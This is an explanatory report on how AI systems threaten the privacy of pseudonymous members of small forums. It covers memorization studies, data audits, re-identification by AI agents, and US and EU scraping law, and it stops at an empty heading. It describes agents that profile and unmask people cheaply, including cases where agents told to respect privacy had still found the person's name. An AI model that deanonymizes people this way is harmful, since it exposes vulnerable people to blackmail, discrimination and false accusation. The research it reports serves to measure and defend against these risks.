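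### Are minority groups more at risk?

Having few copies of a text lowers the risk that a model will memorize it, but unusual content may raise that risk. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a review of privacy harms from AI, reports that studies have linked rare or unique sequences to greater memorization. This is probably because, as in the ferry example, a model can predict an unusual detail only by storing it.

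There is also evidence that unusual content alone is not enough for a model to memorize a text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted passages into a model's training data and found that it needed a fair amount of repetition to learn them word for word. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted excerpts from popular and unpopular books and found little difference in how well models memorized them. If anything, the larger model remembered the popular books slightly better.

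The closest evidence on minority groups is about languages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models memorized more from languages with less training text than from similar languages with more. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the amount of personal information researchers could extract differed greatly across seven languages. It studied fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on a smaller, specialized dataset.

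None of these studies compared posts by patients, LGBTQ people or migrants with anyone else's, though it is reasonable to expect something similar for communities with their own vocabulary. The Omegaverse terms that fans recognized in GPT-3's output are not evidence of it, because a model can learn a community's vocabulary from thousands of stories without being able to repeat any of them.

### What an audit of training data found

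A model can memorize only what its developers collected, and few companies let outsiders inspect that data. But outsiders can inspect CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1 percent of it, searched the captions and the text inside the images with software that detects personal information, and checked the matches by hand.

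They found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and Social Security numbers. They also found 168 résumés and cover letters that they could match to real people online, and estimated from these that the full dataset contains at least 136,000. Some résumés gave a person's disability, race or criminal record, or their children's dates of birth. Twenty-two samples linked someone's full name to being LGBTQ. In one, a high school student had supplied a photo from a queer event for a local news story, and the dataset included both the photo and its caption. The student had agreed only to appear in the story.

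CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, one of its developers said that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset contained only links.

The audit shows that sensitive material gets into training data even when developers expect it and try to filter it out. It does not show that any model repeats the material. The audit mostly counted cases where a name or face was attached, so its totals would not have included a pseudonymous post about HIV medication.

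### One post or fifty copies

Suppose the post about the missed pills exists only on the forum, and a company trains on it once. The best comparison is *Hubble*, in which Wei and colleagues planted texts in a training dataset between 0 and 256 times and tested what the models had learned. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the standard word-for-word test detected no memorization of Wikipedia passages planted four times, but began to detect some at 16 copies. A more sensitive test, which checks only whether a passage has become easier for the model to predict, detected the passages at four copies. So a single post probably leaves a trace in the model, but the trace is too weak for someone to recover the post's text.

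If 50 mirror pages, which automatically republish other sites' content, copied the thread, that would be well above the 16 copies at which exact repetition appeared. In the same model, planted biographies became almost completely recoverable at 16 copies if the attacker already knew most of the person's details. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

*Hubble* also tested something close to the forum's situation by planting conversations under random usernames. Asked to match a username to the right personality description out of ten, the models performed close to chance. They did better at matching a description to its username, with a best result of 34 percent at 64 copies, where guessing would give 10 percent. Someone who asked which forum member teaches at a primary school and takes a ferry might therefore get her pseudonym, but probably wouldn't. Linking the pseudonym to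 her real name is a separate step that doesn't depend on memorization.

Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a dataset of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, because the effect depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the data. They report that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the size of the smaller dataset. By that measure, 50 copies in Llama 3's data would be like a third of one copy in the smaller dataset. But commercial models can also have many more parameters, and larger models memorize text from fewer copies. Nobody has measured the net effect for a text like this one.

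Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, while texts from the last quarter were easier to extract than usual. The forum's operator cannot know at what point in a company's training run her site appeared.

The experiments support the claim that 50 copies are much riskier than one, but it is speculation to say that 50 copies would make a current commercial model repeat the post. The member can delete her own post, but she may not know about the mirror pages that would make a model likely to memorize it.

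### Defenses and a post without a name

Developers have several ways to reduce memorization. Most work best on text with many copies or obvious identifiers, and the post about missed pills may have neither.

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. It would help a great deal if the 50 mirrors were identical, since the model might then see the post only once. But mirrors often add their own headers or cut the text, and software that looks for exact copies can miss them. When Wei and colleagues planted paraphrased biographies instead of exact duplicates, the models still learned the personal details. Removing duplicate pages also leaves repeats within a page, such as when a forum reply quotes the original post, and it does nothing for a post that exists only once. Nasr and colleagues found that versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about as often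 as the ordinary versions.

Filters for personal data look for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested one on invented patient records. They added a made-up drug name to 100 of the records, repeated those records between 1 and 64 times in the training data, and fine-tuned two models on it. OpenAI's Privacy Filter replaced names and addresses with placeholders but left the drug names, and the models leaked them about as much as they did without filtering. The filter would not protect the forum post either, because it would find no name to remove and would leave the pills, the school and the ferry.

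Rewriting worked better. The researchers asked a language model to replace any detail rare enough to identify a patient with a plausible invented one, so the ferry might become a bus. This reduced leakage sharply with little loss of capability, but it offers no formal guarantee, and a developer would have to run every page through a model before training. The test used about 7,000 short records, far fewer than a web crawl contains. Leaving sensitive sites out of the data would be simpler, but a developer would need a rule for recognizing them.

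Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be nearly the same without that example. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it protected the drug names even at 64 copies, but the models learned less from the records than they did with most other methods.

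Differential privacy is hard to apply to web text because it is unclear what should count as one example. If each web page is an example, the guarantee covers only one page at a time, but a community member may have written in several threads, and 50 other pages may have copied her posts. Protecting a person would require knowing who wrote what, and scraped data has no such labels. Carlini and colleagues add in their GPT-2 paper that differentially private training tends to stop a model from learning rare kinds of text. Protecting a small community's posts this way could therefore produce a model that understands the community less well.

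Unlearning means trying to remove a text from a model after training. Huang and colleagues found that the methods they tested often left the memorized text recoverable and made the model worse in general. They concluded that a model reproduces memorized passages with the same abilities it uses for all language, rather than storing them in a separate place. In practice, someone also has to notice the post and ask for its removal, which means giving the company the text she wants forgotten.

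Output filters check a model's answer before the user sees it and block any that match the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped every exact match but still let the same information through when the researchers asked for it in a slightly different style. Blocking exact copies might be enough to protect a novel, but people could learn just as easily from a paraphrase of the member's post that a teacher who takes the ferry has HIV.

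## Can AI expose people without having memorized anything?

Yes, an AI system can expose someone by using text it reads while answering a question, even if it never trained on that text. It can find and summarize an obscure page, infer facts that a post leaves out, or link posts from different places to one person (re-identification). For a small forum, these abilities matter more than memorization, since a model is unlikely to repeat a post that exists only once. The evidence is strongest for people who have written a lot in public and weaker for people such as members of a small support group.

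### Finding a page when someone asks

A chatbot that uses grounding (retrieving web pages to answer a question) can summarize a forum thread for someone who has never heard of the forum. This weakens the thread's obscurity by making it easier to find and understand. Login walls and, in some cases, noindex tags limit this.

Weibo, a Chinese social network, has an AI search feature that retrieves users' posts and summarizes them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, report that in April 2025 users discovered that searching for an account's ID could bring up personal details about its owner. Some suspected the summaries drew on private posts. In another example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Such a detail can matter because pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

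*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent can gather about a named person. Thirty computer scientists agreed to take part, and the researchers gave each system only a name and an affiliation. The researchers' own agent, running on GPT-4o, refused to profile nine of the 30. For each of the other 21, it found about 70 facts in roughly five minutes, and 92 percent were correct. These facts did not come from memory, since four of the five models tested without web access got no facts right. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The agent cost less than $3 per person.

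The researchers chose scholars because scholars have many reliable records online under their real names, so the test shows roughly the most that such an agent can collect. Members of the HIV forum have not given their names, so an agent would first have to work out who they are.

### Inferring what a post leaves out

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to measure how well large language models infer personal details from what people write. In one example, someone complained online about an intersection where they always got stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that turn.

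"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested whether nine models could guess Reddit users' personal attributes from their comments alone. The researchers took 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments and labeled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses did so 95.2 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 86 percent for location and 62.5 percent for income. The researchers estimated that the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers did.

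The researchers inferred the labels from the comments, without confirmation from the users. They also picked subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where people tend to mention personal details, and dropped labels they were unsure of. The result therefore shows that a model could cheaply do the slow work of a careful reader, but not how often either was right about the person.

Removing obvious details from the comments gave only limited protection. After Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete places, names, dates and similar information, GPT-4 still got the commenter's location right about 55 percent of the time, often from regional slang.

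Later studies agree, though their evidence varies in strength. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2025 system called AutoProfiler that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), Agarwalla and Sayer used much simpler classifiers on Reddit comments. These often predicted attributes such as gender and country of origin better than a naive guess, but their performance varied by topic and attribute.

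Staab and colleagues tested eight attributes, but not health or sexuality, which members of obscure communities may most want to hide. On the HIV forum, the diagnosis is already apparent, and the risk is that a model infers everything else, such as a member's town from mentions of a primary school, a ferry and a local word for a pharmacy. On a general social network, a model might guess from a named man's posts that he is gay or ill, which could harm him even if the guess were wrong.

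### Linking posts to a person

Re-identification studies usually report precision, the share of a system's matches that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people it matches correctly. A cautious system that names ten out of a hundred findable people, nine of them correctly, has 90 percent precision and 9 percent recall.

To measure either number, researchers need to know who each account belongs to, and people who are really hiding don't disclose that. Lermen and colleagues mostly worked around this by taking Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removing the identifying details, and checking whether a system could match the two accounts again. In other tests they split one Reddit user's comments into two profiles and tried to match the halves. The table gives their main results.

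| Test | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 338 Hacker News users | Open web | 67 percent | 90 percent |
| Naming 33 scientists from redacted interviews | Open web | 27 percent | 82 percent, judged by hand |
| Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 45 percent | 99 percent |
| Matching Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 profiles | 2.8 percent | 99 percent |
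| Matching Reddit users' older and newer comments | 10,000 profiles | About a third | 99 percent |

A method adapted from a 2008 study found only 0.1 percent of the LinkedIn users' accounts at the same precision. In that study, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymized Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

People who have written more are much easier to identify. In the film test, at 90 percent precision, the system matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who link their accounts publicly are also easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues warn that their recall figures may be too high. They argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, since there is no reason to expect a cautious system to guess more often about strangers.

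Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how much web search helps AI agents identify people. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed the names, and asked the agents who was speaking. The five best setups identified the speaker in 47 to 48 percent of interviews. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) identified 15 to 28 percent without search, so they had learned something about these people in training.

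Hiding names offered little protection. After the researchers also masked other named entities, such as organizations and places, at least one agent still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of a sample of interviews whose speakers agents had identified before. But when Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in redacted form, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. They had no list of the true names, so they may have missed some people. The gap still suggests that results from people with large public profiles overstate the risk to everyone else.

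### Recognizing a writer without searching

The most recent models can sometimes name an author from a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55 percent of cases. It presumably recognized many reviewers from their published papers, since its accuracy was much higher for people it reported as familiar.

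They also tested recent Reddit comments, asking for the username. Fable 5.2 got 31 percent right overall, but its accuracy depended heavily on how often the commenter had posted in that subreddit over the previous year. It identified 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts, 13 percent for people with 1 to 50, and 2 percent for people with none. Reddit shows the username on every comment, so the right answer is a pseudonym, not a real name.

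This result is fairly reassuring for someone who posts only occasionally on a small forum, but worrying for a member who also writes hundreds of comments elsewhere. A model trained on those comments might name her other account after reading one of her forum posts. Desai and colleagues did not test recognition between two pseudonymous accounts on different sites, but the conference reviews show that models can recognize people across different kinds of writing, at least when the subject is the same.

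### Obscurity as a cost

Hartzog and Selinger argue that only people who think information is worth the effort will pursue it. In other words, a search is worth making when its value to the searcher, multiplied by its chance of success, exceeds the effort it takes. As searching gets easier, it becomes worthwhile for people who care less about the information.

Suppose a human investigator spends 20 hours at $50 an hour trying to identify one forum member, for a total of $1,000. An AI agent makes the same attempt for $3, which is within the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile. If each succeeds one time in four, the name must be worth more than $4,000 to justify hiring the investigator, but only more than $12 to justify running the agent.

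| Who might be looking | Value of the name to them | Worth it at $1,000? | Worth it at $3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's abusive former partner | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A parent who wants a teacher with HIV out of the school | $300 | No | Yes |
| A recruiter checking a job applicant | $50 | No | Yes |
| A blackmailer with no particular target | $20 per member | No | Yes |
| A bored stranger | $5 | No | No |

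The member with the abusive former partner gains little from obscurity at either price. The teacher and the job applicant had real protection and lose it. Everybody else on the forum loses it too, because the blackmailer could run the agent on all 300 members for $900. Investigating them all by hand would cost $300,000, and the investigator charges more than $900 for just one. The members nobody had any reason to look for lose the most, because the high cost protected them best. The bored stranger would start looking if the price dropped below $1.25.

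Members who reveal little keep more of their protection. If a $3 search had a 3 percent chance of success, as for the Reddit users with one film in common, it would pay only when the name was worth more than $100. At a 48 percent chance, the name would need to be worth only more than $6.25.

AI has reduced the skill a searcher may need, as well as the cost. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes agents that repeated the Netflix matching with plain-language instructions instead of specially designed statistics. Given only two of a person's film ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the older method.

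Refusals by AI systems could make it harder again to identify people, but so far their effect has been uneven. When Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the developer interface. When Wen and Li told their agents to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent, but in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it while searching. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block misuse reliably, because each step of their method looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

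The cost calculation doesn't predict how many people would try to unmask someone. Many would be too ashamed or too afraid of the law, however little it cost. No study described here measures how often people try to unmask members of small communities, and the price has fallen too recently for the lack of known cases to be very reassuring.

### When the system names the wrong person

Cheaper searches also produce more false matches, because people will run them on members who can't be found. In most of their matching tests, Lermen and colleagues made sure that every person had a true match among the candidates. A real searcher has no such guarantee. They give a formula for what happens when only some people are findable:

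```
precision = (m × r) / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)
```

Here *m* is the share of people who have a true match, *r* is how often the system matches those people correctly, *w* is how often it matches them to the wrong person, and *f* is how often it names anyone for a person who has no match.

Suppose someone tries to match the HIV forum's 300 members to the public profiles of people in the region, and only 30 members have one. The system names the right person for half of those 30 and the wrong person for a tenth. For the other 270, the correct result is no match, but the system still names somebody a tenth of the time. These rates are invented too.

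| Members | Number | Right person named | Wrong person named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a profile among the candidates | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Have none | 270 | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 30 |

Two out of three names on the list are wrong. If all 300 members had profiles, the same system would name 150 people correctly and 30 wrongly, a precision of 83 percent. Someone who saw only the 83 percent figure in an advertisement would greatly overestimate the list's accuracy.

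The 30 people named by mistake may never have visited the forum, so deciding not to post there would not have protected them. They might have to show an employer a negative HIV test to clear themselves. The person who bought the list cannot tell from it which 15 names are right, and may not care.

A careful searcher can avoid most of these mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could still find 9 percent of the findable people, with 90 percent of its matches correct. On the forum, 9 percent would be about three members. Wen and Li found the same pattern in the agents' own confidence ratings. Of all the names suggested by their six strongest agents with web search, 18 to 45 percent were right, depending on the agent. Of the names an agent rated as high confidence, 89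 to 97 percent were right. So a patient blackmailer is likely to expose a few real members of the forum, while a careless parent is more likely to accuse a stranger.

### Is privacy "not just memorization"?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that research on language models has focused on the wrong danger. They sort privacy incidents into five types: models repeating training data, leaks of users' chats, agents passing on information they can access, inference of personal attributes, and the gathering of scattered public facts. They used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4 percent dealt with repetition of training data, 43.6 percent with chat leaks, 5.8 percent with inference, and 0.2 percent with the gathering of public facts.

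For a post that exists once on a small forum, the evidence supports them. They write that text appearing fewer than four times in training poses no significant risk of word-for-word repetition, and the planted-text experiments described earlier are broadly consistent with this. But an agent can read that post today, no matter how rarely it appeared in anyone's training data.

Mireshghallah and Li's claim that repetition of general training data is "overrated" is too strong for text with many copies. Nasr and colleagues got phone numbers and addresses out of ChatGPT in 2023. The line between memorization and inference has also become harder to draw since Mireshghallah and Li wrote. A model that recognizes a reviewer's style relies on what it learned about that person in training, even though it repeats no passage. The open-weight models that identified up to 28 percent of Wen and Li's interviews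 without searching also relied on what they learned in training. Researchers who test only for repeated passages would miss this kind of memory.

The count of papers reflects where researchers worked, not where people were harmed, and it leaves out the 2026 studies of re-identification. Mireshghallah and Li support their ranking of dangers mostly with demonstrations and reported exposures, such as the one on Weibo. These show that exposure by the newer routes is possible, but not how many people it has harmed.

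### What a training opt-out prevents

If the forum's operator refuses AI training and companies honor the refusal, their future models will not learn from the threads. This reduces more than the risk of models repeating posts. A model trained on years of a member's posts might learn to link her writing style to her pseudonym, and then identify her as the author of unsigned text elsewhere. Desai and colleagues' Reddit results suggest that this is less likely when a model has seen less of her writing.

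The opt-out doesn't protect posts that a model reads after training, such as a thread that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Anyone who can open the forum can copy a member's posts into a chatbot and ask where she lives. An agent that matches her posts to a public profile can run on any model its owner chooses, including open-weight models that no company can withdraw.

The refusal also covers just one site. If the teacher has written hundreds of comments on Reddit, a model may be able to identify her from them, even if she deletes them now. Rewriting a post with AI before publishing it helps somewhat. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 10.4 percent of the commenters instead of 16.8 percent. But her rewritten post still has to mention the pharmacy and the missed pills, or nobody on the forum can answer her question.

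## What does the law protect when a page is public but hard to find?

The law does little to protect obscurity itself. In the United States, companies bring most of the lawsuits over scraping (the automated copying of web pages), and they rely mainly on copyright, contract and property law. In the European Union, privacy law still largely covers personal information after it becomes public, and copyright law lets authors opt out of having AI developers copy their work for training. These rights are hard for an individual to use. A member of the HIV forum would usually have to prove that a company had her post, and a person she had written about could not use the copyright opt-out.

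### Practical obscurity in American law

In *Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in the practical obscurity of personal information in some publicly available records. According to *The Great Scrape*, a California Law Review article on scraping and privacy, many courts have agreed that public exposure does not end a person's privacy interest. The Supreme Court has also held that people can reasonably expect privacy in data about where their cars have been, even though anyone on the street could have seen them. But that ruling applied the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government, so it would not help a forum member against an AI company.

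Such cases are exceptions. Hartzog writes in *On the Right to Obscurity* that American lawmakers and judges routinely recognize intrusions into secluded spaces and breaches of secrecy or confidentiality, but have largely failed to protect obscurity. The post about the missed pills was obscure, but it fits none of the recognized categories. The member put it on an open website, so nobody intruded on her by reading it. It was not a secret, because 300 people and any passing visitor could see it, and none of them had promised to keep it confidential.

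Some privacy statutes do not protect publicly available data. A company could argue that a thread anyone can read without an account is publicly available, even if it has a noindex tag. Requiring a login would weaken that argument.

Most lawsuits over scraping therefore rest on laws that have little to do with privacy. *The Great Scrape* describes decades of litigation, mostly between companies and mostly about property and contract, with wins for both scrapers and sites. It quotes the scholar Andrew Sellars, who called the legal status of scraping "something just shy of unknowable". Courts have rarely considered the interests of the people whose information the companies were fighting over.

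### Ignoring robots.txt

Ignoring robots.txt does not by itself break the US law against getting around digital locks, according to a federal court in New York. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and Everyday Health, sued OpenAI for scraping its sites after their robots.txt files had disallowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. One claim relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A technology does this if its ordinary operation requires the copyright owner's authority for access, for example through a password.

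The court dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the passage in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* A crawler only has to ignore the request to read the page.

Ziff Davis then asked to add more serious allegations that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and reconfigured the bot to bypass them. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused the request on December 18, reasoning that even if all of this were true, robots.txt stops a bot only when the bot's maker chooses to obey it.

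The ruling is one trial court's reading of one section of copyright law. Goldman notes that it does not decide whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case their servers) or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law on unauthorized access to computers. Courts have said little about either question, and his search of a legal database for decisions mentioning robots.txt or robot exclusion returned 17 results. The Supreme Court has suggested that access to a website may depend on whether technological "gates" are up or down, and Goldman expects scrapers to cite the lawn comparison to argue that robots.txt is not a gate.

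The HIV forum's noindex tags would presumably be an even weaker basis for a claim under section 1201(a), since a search crawler has to fetch the page to read the tag.

### Barriers that do count

Legal claims have a better chance when they involve technology that blocks bots without their cooperation. Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025. SerpApi sells a tool that automatically collects Google's search results, and Reddit alleges that Perplexity used it to gather snippets of Reddit posts and answer questions from them. Google protects its results with SearchGuard, a system of CAPTCHAs and browser tests meant to let people through and stop bots. Reddit says SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors.

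On July 31, 2026, a federal court in New York allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims to proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any person may read. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. On this view, the law can bar programs from a page that any person may read.

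A California court reached a different result that month when it dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. It ruled that blocking scrapers from public search results did not by itself make scraping them circumvention (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners of the results (Law360, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). The New York court thought Reddit had alleged enough because Reddit could point to its user agreement and to terms in its contract with Google that required protection against unauthorized access.

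In another California case, a judge let YouTube creators continue their suit against ByteDance. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections while collecting videos to train AI. The judges in all of these cases decided only whether the claims could go ahead, not what the defendants actually did.

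An operator who wants legal protection as well as a practical obstacle should therefore use a login wall, a CAPTCHA or a server block rather than rely on robots.txt alone. She would also need authority from the copyright owners, who on most forums are the members. Reddit relies on its user agreement for this. If the HIV forum has terms that members accept when they register to post, it could probably get this authority by adding a line to them.

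This protection would end once someone had the text. The New York court dismissed one of Reddit's DMCA claims because SearchGuard controls who can access the content but not what they do with it afterward.

### Deleted posts in the SerpApi case

The New York ruling comes closer than the other American cases to recognizing what forum members care about. Reddit lets users delete their posts, and it argued that scrapers undermine this by keeping copies. The court found that deletion allows people to talk candidly about subjects such as mental health, addiction and trauma. But it treated the loss as damage to Reddit's reputation, which helped give Reddit the right to sue.

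The court also rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can bring these claims, since the DMCA allows a suit by "any person injured". A forum member harmed by a scraper that broke through a login wall might try to use the same reading. That reading is untested for complaints about exposure, because the court tied Reddit's injuries to the DMCA's purpose of making networks safe places to share copyrighted work.

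A platform's interests also differ from its members'. Reddit has licensed its content to Google for search results and AI tools, and to OpenAI for AI tools. In August 2026, SerpApi filed antitrust counterclaims alleging that Reddit serves Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and serves everyone else one that forbids it. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, also reports that Reddit's users keep ownership of their posts but give the company a permanent license that it can pass on to others. Its privacy policy says that by using the service, they direct Reddit to share their information publicly and freely. If Reddit wins, AI companies may have to pay for a post about addiction, but the writer will gain no say in whether they can use it.

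Licensing may still be better for her than scraping. Reddit has a tool that notifies licensees when a user deletes a post so that they can remove it too, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. Companies that scrape the post don't get this notice.

### Reddit's suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025 without claiming copyright infringement. It accused the company of scraping its site to train Claude after being asked not to, and of training on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent" (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2025). Reddit's five claims are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition.

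Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copying and so belonged under copyright law. The choice of law matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies defend training on books, is a defense to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Federal copyright law overrides a state claim that protects the same rights, unless the claim has an extra element that changes its nature.

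In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson found extra elements in all five claims and sent the case back to state court. The extra elements concerned how Anthropic got access, the burden on Reddit's servers, Reddit's privacy promises to its users, and alleged misrepresentations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, cautions that the order decided only which court would hear the case. The parts of the order that read like findings that Anthropic broke Reddit's rules rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

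Anthropic repeated the copyright argument in the state court. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, 2026 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn appeared receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

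The outcome is hard to predict, partly because the New York court applied the same extra-element test and dismissed two of Reddit's claims against SerpApi and Perplexity, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Different facts may explain the dismissal. SerpApi took snippets from Google's pages, whereas Reddit accuses Anthropic of visiting Reddit's own site in breach of its terms.

If Reddit's theory succeeds, it could help smaller communities by giving legal weight to the promises a site makes to its members. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the March order suggests that other plaintiffs may bring similar claims in state courts. The HIV forum's operator would have a stronger case if the forum had written terms that forbade scraping and promised to remove deleted posts. She would still have to show that the terms bound the crawler's owner. A trespass claim would be harder,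 since a single pass through the threads of 300 people would barely burden the server.

The operator would also have to bring the case herself, because any contract with the crawler's owner is hers. Fourteen months after Reddit sued, the two companies were still arguing about whether copyright law blocked the claims, and a volunteer could not afford a case that long.

### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives forum members rights of their own. It covers information about identifiable people, named or not, and according to *The Great Scrape* it largely protects that information even when it is publicly available. Public access to a forum therefore does not by itself give anyone the right to collect its threads.

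A company might reply that it does not know who the pseudonymous members are. That reply gets weaker as re-identification gets cheaper.

Lawenda's survey of opt-outs shows how a careful European researcher handles public web data. He collected mainly robots.txt files, home pages and terms pages, and never logged in anywhere. He still treated the domain names of private individuals as personal data, used what he collected only for research, and left other people's texts out of the published dataset. A crawler gathering training data from a support forum collects far more sensitive material, and its operator wants to keep the text.

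*The Great Scrape* argues that scraping personal data violates nearly every principle on which privacy laws rest. Several of these principles apply to the forum, because members wrote to get advice and the developer uses their words to build a product without telling them or asking for consent. The article does not conclude that all scraping should be illegal, because search engines, journalists and researchers depend on it. An AI company can also argue that its use is justified, so a member relying on these principles might not win.

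She could still ask a developer whether it holds her posts and ask it to delete them, since access and deletion are among those principles. But she would have to show that the posts are hers. She might do this by adding a code from the company to her forum profile, which would give the company a record linking a named teacher to an HIV diagnosis. Some members would reasonably prefer to leave their posts with the company.

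The right to have Google remove results from searches for one's own name would not help her yet, because her name does not appear on the forum. It would become useful if another site published her name.

### The European copyright opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organizations, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4, the general exception behind TDMRep, also covers commercial AI developers. Under Article 4(3), rightholders can opt out, but they must do so "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online.

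The EU's 2024 AI Act reinforces this by requiring companies that provide general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them (Article 53(1)(c)). An author who has refused in a legally valid form therefore does not have to contact each company.

Nobody has settled which forms of refusal count. Following the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. The code also leaves room for refusals made by appropriate means it does not describe. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of recognized methods, but it had not published the list by October 2026.

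Lawenda's comparison of five countries shows that national laws differ too. Germany recognizes a refusal for online works only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, and Hungary requires the objection in advance. Slovakia's law requires no particular form, although courts there must interpret it in line with the directive.

Courts have not yet set a clear rule for robots.txt. In 2024 the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine indexing a website. The same year, an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough against a news monitoring service. If other courts followed the Amsterdam court, many existing opt-outs could fail. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, 20 to 42 percent of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers named only one company's crawlers.

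The HIV forum would therefore have a stronger legal position with an entry that refuses AI training in general, such as the token that four large companies have agreed to honor, than with a list of crawlers' names. Its noindex tags are machine-readable but concern search listings, so a court would probably not treat them as a refusal of data mining.

### The Hamburg ruling

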